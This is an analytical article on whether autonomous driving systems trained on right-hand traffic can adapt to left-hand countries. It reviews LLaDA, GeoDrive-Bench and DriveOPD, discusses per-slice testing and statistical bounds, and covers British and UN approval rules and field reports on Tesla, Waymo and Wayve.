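A country's driving handbook contains some of what a map omits. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA (Large Language Driving Assistant), an early method that uses the handbook. It needs no extra training. Its inputs are the current plan, descriptions of the scene and of anything unexpected, and the text of the local handbook.

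LLaDA prompts the language model GPT-4 for one or two keywords that fit the plan and the situation. It searches the handbook for paragraphs containing those words, then prompts GPT-4 with them to produce a new plan. For example, a car's plan is to turn right at a red light in New York City, and another driver honks. The search finds the rule on turning at red lights, and the new plan is to wait.

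To apply this to driving, Li and colleagues combined LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a planner built on a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-Driver on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it on the Boston part. GPT-Driver planned a path, LLaDA wrote guidelines based on local rules, and GPT-Driver then planned again.

| Planner in Boston | Average path error | Error at 3 s | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
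| GPT-Driver | 0.63 m | 1.04 m | 0.58% |
| GPT-Driver with LLaDA | 0.62 m | 1.02 m | 0.56% |

The path error fell by a centimetre. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so this gain could be due to chance. They also give no result for GPT-Driver trained on Boston data, which would show how much room there was for improvement. As a rough comparison, fine-tuning on local recordings cut the path error of another planner, SparseDrive-S, by 34% in the same move.

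The open-loop test is part of the cause, because the car always starts where a human driver put it. The guidelines may also be too general to change the planner's path. For an unprotected right turn in Singapore, LLaDA's advice to a Californian driver was to yield to all other traffic and pedestrians. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't mention that the turn crosses the oncoming lane or specify where the car should end up.

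The advice was more useful to people. Li and colleagues showed 24 participants eight cases along with the relevant local law. In about 70% of answers, participants rated the instructions as strictly following the law, and in 83% they rated them as very or extremely helpful. Three quarters of the participants were from the United States, so this is weak evidence of how local drivers would judge the advice.

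LLaDA was too slow to run inside a vehicle's control loop, and it depends on an accurate description of the scene. Such descriptions are easy to get wrong. One caption in the paper mistakenly describes Singapore as having right-hand traffic and California as having left-hand traffic. LLaDA's advice in that example, to keep left in Singapore, was correct.

### Testing whether models know the local rules

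LLaDA receives the location and looks up the rules. Ma and colleagues' GeoDrive-Bench tests whether a vision-language model can work out the country from an image and apply its rules without help. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions come from China and the United States, where traffic keeps right, and from the UK, Japan, Singapore and India, where it keeps left.

The questions cover perception (such as what a sign means), prediction, planning and "region". Region questions are about a rule that may not be visible in the scene, and the model has to recognise the country from clues such as number plates before it can answer. Many of the wrong options would be right in another country. To check that a question depended on local rules, Ma and colleagues kept the scene fixed and substituted other countries' rules.

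Experts reviewed only a random tenth of the candidate questions, although the paper describes the questions as human-validated. A language model checked the full set, and it agreed with the experts 91% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then used the questions to train models with a method called DriveOPD. It runs two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, with the country's name removed. The student receives only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and training makes its probabilities for each piece of text closer to the teacher's by minimising:

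L = E[D_KL(π_teacher(· | image, question, handbook) ‖ π_student(· | image, question))]

NOMAD uses the same measure of difference to keep a policy close to its old behaviour, while DriveOPD uses it to move a model towards the behaviour of a copy that is given the rules. This copy is the teacher, and it doesn't change during training, which takes six to eight hours on four graphics processors.

The table shows results for InternVL3-8B, which scored highest of the seven untrained models when given only the image and the question. Each figure is a simple average of the published scores for the four kinds of question, so it differs slightly from the accuracy over all questions.

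| Country | Traffic side | Image and question only | With the relevant rule | After DriveOPD, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | right | 64.0% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| United States | right | 72.3% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| UK | left | 64.0% | 70.3% | 75.6% |
| Japan | left | 48.0% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Singapore | left | 66.1% | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| India | left | 72.4% | 75.5% | 79.5% |

Over all questions, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 77.3% with DriveOPD. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved from 57.9% to 75.7%.

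Before training, InternVL3-8B averaged 68.1% for right-hand countries and 62.6% for left-hand ones. Japan accounts for nearly all of this gap, since the other three left-hand countries averaged 67.5%. The model answered only 17.6% of the Japanese perception questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options. Japan's stop sign is an inverted red triangle, which resembles a give-way sign elsewhere, and models often detected it but applied the wrong rule. Adding the rule to the prompt raised the score to 95.8%. Japan's low score was therefore due more to its signs than to driving on the left.

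The pattern differs on region questions, where DriveOPD training improved both groups without narrowing the gap between them. The right-hand countries led by about 9 points before training (43.8% against 34.4%) and about 10 points afterwards (66.7% against 56.9%). The traffic side may not be the reason for the gap, because one group has only two countries and the questions differ for each country.

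### Do the gains carry over to new questions?

Ma and colleagues trained DriveOPD on all 5,053 questions in the benchmark and tested it on the same questions. They point out that training never used the correct answers, but the teacher had the handbook, and InternVL3-8B answers 77.2% of the questions correctly when it has the relevant rule. The student could therefore have learned many correct answers from the teacher without learning rules it could apply to a new scene. It saw each question only once, which makes memorising less likely but doesn't rule it out. Testing on questions kept out of training, preferably from different roads, would show whether the student can apply the rules to new scenes.

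Models can also answer many of the questions without seeing the images. The untrained InternVL3-8B answered 48.5% correctly this way, or 65.5% when given the relevant rule. Ma and colleagues suggest that models often succeed by choosing a cautious action such as slowing down. They don't report results without images for DriveOPD, so part of its gain could come from the wording of the questions.

DriveOPD made the models less likely to follow an irrelevant rule. When Ma and colleagues replaced the relevant rule with one from another section of the same country's handbook, InternVL3-8B's score on region questions fell from 61% to 40%. After DriveOPD, the same substitution lowered the score only from 67% to 63%. But every substitute rule came from the correct country, so the test doesn't show what a model would do in London if given the American handbook, which is the more dangerous mistake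 for a car that crosses a border.

### From a correct answer to a correct path

A model that answered every GeoDrive-Bench question correctly might still drive incorrectly, because a multiple-choice answer such as "give way to oncoming traffic" doesn't specify a path, speed or timing. The benchmark doesn't measure these, and Ma and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work.

A written rule can affect driving only if the planner receives it in a form it can use and has learned how to act on it. A planner trained only in Boston may receive the words "keep left" and still drive on the right, because nothing in its training linked those words to a position on the road. LLaDA's small effect on GPT-Driver may be an example of this.

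A language model can read the handbook once, before deployment, and help engineers configure the rest of the system. It could set the region input of a planner trained on both sides of the road, list manoeuvres to remove from mirrored data, such as turns on red, or suggest penalties for a simulator like NOMAD's. Because this happens before the car drives, a person can check the settings, and the language model's slowness doesn't matter.

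The settings still need careful wording. For example, Ma and colleagues write that turning right on red is generally prohibited in Japan and allowed under most conditions in the United States. But the Japanese equivalent of that American turn is a left turn, which they correctly use in their more detailed list of scenarios.

### Simulated and generated images

NOMAD can't train a planner that works from camera images, because its simulator doesn't produce any. Such a planner needs images of left-hand traffic together with the correct paths. A graphics simulator or a generative video model can supply the images, and self-play on a local map can supply the paths.

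In a graphics simulator such as CARLA, engineers build the roads and program the traffic. They can switch the side of the road that cars drive on, then change the weather, light, number of cars or camera position one at a time, which is impossible on a real street. The labels are exact because the software placed every object. Zhu and colleagues tested AnyD in CARLA with left-hand traffic.

However, rendered images differ from real ones, and a planner may rely on details that exist only in the simulator. Wang and colleagues mention two established remedies, varying how the scene looks and varying the vehicle's physics. These make a planner less sensitive to appearance and handling, but they can't add a type of junction or a traffic rule that the engineers left out.

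Generative video models learn from recordings and can produce clips that look more like real footage. Wang and colleagues cite TeraSim-World, a 2025 proposal for generating driving scenarios worldwide with a video model called Cosmos-Drive. They warn that such models may not generate accurate scenarios for cities missing from their training data. The concern is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

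A video model trained only on right-hand traffic has the same gap as a planner, because its training does not determine what it should generate when a developer asks for left-hand traffic. A request for "a street in London" might produce brick terraces and red buses, with every vehicle driving on the right. Adding these clips to the planner's training data would raise the count of "London" scenes in a coverage report while teaching the planner to drive on the right in London.

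A developer can reduce this risk by giving the generator the lanes and the position of every vehicle, if it accepts such inputs. The generator then only has to draw the scene, but it may still draw it incorrectly. In right-hand traffic, cars to the right of the camera are mostly parked or moving in the same direction, so the footage shows them from behind. A generator trained on such footage might draw tail lights on an oncoming car in London because the car is on the right. A planner trained on those clips would learn a false cue about which way cars are moving.

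Ordinary quality scores can miss such errors if the test footage comes from the same countries as the training footage. A more direct check is to generate a few hundred clips of left-hand traffic and compare the direction each vehicle appears to face with the direction of its lane. Someone familiar with British roads should also check the signs, road markings and roundabouts.

Realistic clips still might not improve driving on real roads. The results for NOMAD and for AnyD in CARLA don't settle this, because both come from simulated driving. A useful experiment would train one planner on right-hand recordings plus generated left-hand clips, a second on the same recordings plus mirrored clips, and a third with a few hours of real left-hand driving added. All three would drive the same left-hand routes. Mirrored clips cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to pay for generated ones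 unless they lead to better driving.

If the generator lacks footage of left-hand traffic, that gap is easier to close than the planner's, because a video model can learn how a street looks without records of the driver's actions. The dashcam videos of left-hand traffic in CROWD could therefore serve as training data for a generator.

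## Testing whether the gap is closed

Mirrored scenes, local recordings and generated clips can all fill the same empty cell in a coverage report, but the developer still has to test the function's driving to find out whether it has learned to drive on the left. For example, a company might have trained a function in the United States, fine-tuned it on recordings from London and now want to use it across Britain.

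### Testing in places kept out of training

A random split of the London recordings could put the same junctions in the training and test sets. Dividing the data by city avoids this. The company could train on London, test on Leeds during development and use Glasgow only for the final test. The final test needs a separate city because Leeds becomes a less reliable test each time engineers change the training to fix failures they found there.

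The places to hold out depend on what the company wants to claim. Holding out a few London boroughs is enough for a claim about unfamiliar London streets, but the company needs to hold out a whole country to claim that the function can enter a new country that drives on the left without local training. With data from Britain, Australia and Japan, it could train on two countries and test on the third, repeating this until each had been the test country once. If the function did well in Britain and Australia but badly in Japan, the side of the road would be an unlikely cause, because all three countries drive on the left, and differences in signs or road layout would be more likely.

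A single test district can also mislead, since the Boston-trained SparseDrive planner's collision rate varied fivefold between districts of Singapore.

### Scoring each slice

A total score can conceal a severe failure in a small slice. In this invented test set, the failure rate in left-hand traffic is about the same as that of Wang and colleagues' Boston policy in Singapore:

| Slice | Scenes | Failure rate | Failures |
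|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand traffic | 100 | 58% | 58 |
| Right-hand traffic | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |
| All scenes | 10,000 | 5.5% | 553 |

If the function handled both sides equally well, the total would be 5.0%. The gap adds only half a percentage point, and two test sets of this size would differ by that much by chance in nearly one comparison in ten. In Britain, however, every scene has left-hand traffic, so the expected failure rate there is 58%.

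The total failure rate can fall even while the gap gets worse. Suppose an update reduces the failure rate in right-hand traffic to 4% but raises it to 90% in left-hand traffic. There are then 396 + 90 = 486 failures, and the total failure rate falls to 4.9%.

A hundred scenes are enough to reveal a problem this large, since the 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 48% to 68%. Smaller slices give much less precise estimates. If only five of the scenes contain a roundabout and the function fails in three of them, the interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The company should print the number of scenes beside every percentage and collect more scenes where the interval is too wide to be useful.

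The attributes on the coverage list are a good starting point for choosing slices. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its request for European approval, shows how much an evaluation can leave out. Its fleet-wide studies separate results by type of road, by time period and by whether the software or a person was driving. They don't control for traffic density, weather, light or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla acknowledges that these could influence when drivers switch the system on, which would bias the comparison. The studies also don't separate results by traffic side, and the software's collision rates come from North America, so they are little help in judging how it drives in Australia.

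### Counting wrong-side driving in closed loop

The driving function has to control the car during the test, and the other vehicles must follow local traffic rules. If the function drives every vehicle, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the test could miss an error that all the vehicles share.

Busy streets are an easy test, since the function can follow the car ahead. The company should also test runs that start where the function has to choose a side of the road with few cues, such as leaving a car park onto an empty road, finishing a U-turn or coming out of a one-way street. Runs should last longer than nine seconds, so that a slow drift has time to show.

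Success and collision rates can both miss wrong-side driving, so it should be counted separately. If the map stores the legal direction of each lane, software can record an event whenever the car's centre spends more than a second in a lane that runs against its heading. A reviewer can then remove the legitimate cases, such as passing a parked van.

Narrow lanes without a centre line need a different test, such as whether the car moves left when it meets another vehicle. The company should also divide the number of events by the number of opportunities for them. Four wrong-side exits in 50 right turns is an alarming rate, but it may sound acceptable when reported as four events in 1,000 kilometres.

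Some faults leave the car in the correct lane. For example, a function that checks the wrong direction at a junction may pull out too close to traffic from the right. The company can test for this by measuring how many seconds away the nearest car was when the function pulled out, and comparing that gap with the gaps human drivers leave at the same junction.

On real roads, a safety driver will usually intervene before the car crosses over. The test software should therefore save the path that the function was planning at that moment, so that the company can also count the crossings that the driver prevented.

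### Retesting the old side

If the function will still be used in the United States, the company should check for forgetting by repeating the American tests with the same slices and wrong-side count. A private car that crosses between France and Britain also needs a test of the crossing itself, because a function that uses the last few seconds of driving as an input might keep driving on the old side.

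Both tests need repeating after later updates. A release that improves roundabouts in one country can change them in another.

### How much a clean result proves

By the 3/n rule, 300 independent trials without a failure leave an upper 95% bound of about 1%. The exact bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of such a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

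A function that completes 300 right turns without a failure could therefore still fail at about one turn in a hundred. A taxi that makes 50 such turns a day would fail about every other day. The company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. One failure in the 300 turns would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that each trial is a separate chance to fail. Suppose the 300 turns consist of 20 passes through each of 15 junctions, and whether the function fails depends only on the junction's design. Then there are only 15 separate chances to fail, and the bound is about 18%.

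A clean run is also weaker evidence if the company tested several versions and reported only the best. A version that fails at 1% of turns has about a 5% chance of a clean run. If the company tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one has a clean run is about 40%. Each new version therefore needs fresh trials, and the company should report the earlier results as well.

Tesla's European evidence includes 6,974 roundabout tests on fixed routes in six cities. The software passed 98.9% of them, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, the upper bound on the rate of safety-critical events would be about one in 2,300 tests. The true bound is probably looser, because fixed routes pass through the same roundabouts repeatedly.

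### Using the function while a gap remains

If a company wants to start a service before its tests are complete, the simplest precaution is to restrict the function to places where it has done well. The car compares its position with an approved area and disables the function outside it. This works better for traffic side than for most gaps, because the car's location determines which side traffic uses, but not whether a cyclist is about to swerve.

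A location limit doesn't help with a gap inside the approved area, such as a diverging diamond interchange in an American city. Roads also change after the company approves them. According to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a software problem could lead them into closed motorway construction zones, and three of its cars drove into such a zone on 5 November. California then banned the company's cars from the state's freeways. LBC doesn't attribute the incidents to missing training data, but they show why a list of approved roads needs current information about closures. The ban is itself a location limit, which Waymo voluntarily extended to freeways elsewhere in the US while continuing to offer rides on city streets.

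Another option is to keep a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary, but the driver may be looking elsewhere or may not realise in time what the car is about to do. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 28 metres before responding. The Boston-trained cars in Singapore collided head-on after 3.3 seconds.

Tesla monitors its drivers with a camera. In North America, the system issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. That is about 13 million lane changes, though Tesla regards the percentage as evidence that drivers are attentive. Attentive drivers don't always prevent mistakes either. In *Tesla FSD Supervised review*, Eden (2025) describes a car in Sydney signalling to make an illegal right turn. Eden turned off the indicator, expecting the car to continue straight, but it turned the indicator back on and made the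 turn. He had noticed the mistake but chosen not to disengage the system.

The car can also try to detect unfamiliar conditions, then hand over to a person or stop. But a detector based on an image network could miss that traffic is driving on the other side of the road, and it can raise too many false alarms. Suppose one minute in 1,000 contains something the function can't handle, and the detector flags 90% of those minutes and 5% of the rest. In 1,000 minutes it would raise about 51 alarms, 50 of them false. Passengers and supervisors would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would probably miss more real problems.

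Even a correct alarm can come too late. Braking gently from 50 km/h takes four to five seconds and about 32 metres, so a car that has already crossed into the oncoming lane may not be able to stop before it meets another vehicle. If it does stop, it is still in that lane. Stopping can be a nuisance or a danger elsewhere too. The Straits Times' *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* reports that a string of cars operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stalled in central China in 2026, stranding passengers. The article doesn't explain why.

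When the gap is which side of the road traffic uses, checking the car's position against a list of approved countries is more reliable than using an image network to detect unusual-looking streets. The network is more useful for gaps that a map can't reveal, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

### Approval in Britain

Britain has separate rules for services with and without a safety driver. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that Wayve and Uber chose the older rules, under which Transport for London (TfL) licensed their cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car.

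The newer route allows passenger services without a driver. Its regulations took effect on 15 May 2026 and allow permits lasting up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. Popa reports that by 4 September no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out what a company must provide. It has to describe the ODD and the area of the service, and submit a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also drive lawfully, which in Britain includes keeping left. The assessment then has three parts:

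1. Assessors audit the company's processes, including how it runs scenario tests and whether its simulations are credible.
2. They review the evidence in the safety case.
3. They run their own spot tests, using a mixture of real roads, test tracks and simulation.

A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Once the cars are in use, the company must report serious incidents within 24 hours. It must also notify the authorities before making certain changes to the hardware or software, which matters here because an update can reopen a coverage gap.

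The vehicle requirements don't specify what the training data must contain. A company could qualify without any British recordings if its cars drove well enough, and even thousands of hours of them wouldn't guarantee that it qualified. The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of test scenarios for each road type either, so the applicant has to argue that its tests are sufficient.

### The new UN rules

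The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations voted for its first rules on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two texts with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains countries have to write into their own law. Under the other, UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise one another's approvals.

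Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July and will treat it as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The British guidance already bases system assessments on an earlier draft.

Like the British scheme, the UN rules rely on a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system obeys traffic laws and is as safe as a competent and careful driver, but the rules don't prescribe fixed tests. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after approval (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation set no quantitative performance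 requirements. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own number of left-hand test scenarios and its own acceptable failure rate.

The rules also cover what happens when a system reaches its limits. According to AUTOCRYPT, systems that rely on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled stop.

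Mutual recognition could make it easier to take a driving function into a new country, but it doesn't provide evidence of how the function drives there. A safety case based entirely on German roads contains no tests in left-hand traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that would help by having manufacturers explain how they apply the careful-driver standard while "accounting for national specificities". The side of the road that traffic drives on is an obvious example, although the proposal doesn't mention it.

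### Tesla in Australia and New Zealand

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, turn and change lanes on most kinds of road, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Selected American drivers received an early version about five years before the software reached Australia. Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Supervised V14 in Australia and New Zealand* reports that Tesla first tested the software in Australia on closed tracks and with a small group of drivers around Melbourne and Sydney. Tesla released version 13 to the public in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025, and version 14 for newer cars in June 2026. According to Tesla, version 14 drives more smoothly through roundabouts and drifts less within lanes when there is no need to.

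Eden drove more than 430 kilometres with version 13 and completed most trips without touching the controls after setting off. The car entered roundabouts without hesitation. Its main faults were the illegal right turn, moving into the right lane too late and parking badly. Eden attributes the illegal turn partly to Google Maps, which supplied the route, but the car also failed to obey a "no right turn" sign. Right turns cross oncoming traffic in Australia, and the car waited for the junction to clear before turning. Nothing in his account suggests that it had trouble keeping to the correct side of the road.

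*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes a longer test with a less favourable result. Zheng and his colleagues at the University of Queensland used a Model Y with FSD every day for more than 100 days and recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation. That is about five a day, but the article gives no distance, so we can't calculate a rate per kilometre. They never completed a trip without an intervention.

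Many of the errors recurred in the same situations:

- The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge.
- In places with time-restricted speed limits, such as school zones, the driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time. On one occasion, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening.
- When the car ahead stopped near a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because he feared that FSD would stop on the tracks.
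- At a zipper merge, where vehicles from two lanes take turns, neither the Tesla nor the other vehicle slowed down.
- The car often struggled at complex roundabouts and on steep or poorly marked streets crowded with parked cars.

It also mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians and became less accurate in bad weather. Zheng concludes that most of the incidents involved everyday situations and that preventing some would require clearer roads as well as better software. He links the weaving at the bridge to road markings and layouts that confuse automated systems. He doesn't attribute any of the errors to missing training data or to driving on the left.

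Failures at roundabouts are the most plausible to blame on the traffic side, because vehicles go round them in the opposite direction in Australia. But Eden notes that early versions of FSD also had trouble with roundabouts in the United States, so the software may have a more general problem with them. To separate the two explanations, Tesla or an independent tester would have to run the same software version at similar roundabouts in both countries and compare the failure rates. There is even less reason to suspect the traffic side in failures at school zones and railway crossings.

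Eden's and Zheng's results are hard to compare because the two testers drove different models in different states, and Zheng's test ran for months while Eden's lasted a few days. They also intervened differently. On his first two days, Eden let the car miss turns to see what it would do, so those faults didn't interrupt the trip.

Neither account describes the car drifting into oncoming traffic, which is mildly encouraging. Even if Eden's 430 kilometres contained no such event, the upper 95% bound on the rate would be about one every 140 kilometres, far too high for an ordinary driver. Zheng's test covers many more days, but his article describes only a selection of the 500 events. He and his colleagues have started White Box Autonomy, a public archive of such events. If it adds distances and the number of turns and roundabouts attempted, other researchers could calculate failure rates for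 each slice.

### Waymo and Wayve in London

Waymo began its preparations in London with people driving its cars. Eastern Eye reported in January 2026 that the company had 24 cars in the city. Unlike most American crossings, British zebra crossings have flashing yellow lights on striped poles, and drivers typically rely on subtle eye contact with pedestrians. Manual driving records such details and lets engineers check whether the software recognises them. It doesn't test whether the driving function would keep left, because a person is steering.

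Waymo later tested the cars with a safety driver. It had hoped to open a full service by September 2026, but in November it still had no permit, and Auto Express doesn't expect one before 2027 (*Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). TfL hadn't issued operational guidelines either. These regulatory delays don't show that the cars drove badly in London.

Auto Express also reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than an average human driver over 220 million miles up to March 2026. Waymo had no London service during that period, so this figure can't replace a separate result for London.

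Wayve and Uber opened their supervised autonomous ride service in London on 3 September 2026. TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Wayve (2026) says passengers can travel anywhere in London except to and from its airports. That is a large area for so few cars, and it includes many kinds of junction and many roadworks.

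Wayve developed its driving model in Britain, so the London service provides little evidence of whether a gap in traffic-side coverage has been closed. It mainly tests whether the model can handle a difficult city on the side of the road best covered in its development.

UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, citing the magazine Autocar, describes a car that stopped behind a parked vehicle in Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around it. The report doesn't link the error to the training data, and a parked car can resemble the end of a queue on either side of the road.

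The safety driver limits the harm from such mistakes but makes it less clear who pays if one causes a crash. A 2018 law requires insurers to compensate people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that this rule may not apply when a person has to supervise the car.

The trial could still produce useful evidence if Wayve published the distance driven and the number of wrong-side events, including any that the safety driver prevented. If 15 cars each drove 150 kilometres a day, they would cover about 200,000 kilometres in three months. If no wrong-side events occurred, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about one every 67,000 kilometres. Comparing this result with the same count from American roads would show whether Wayve's model drives equally well on both sides of the road.
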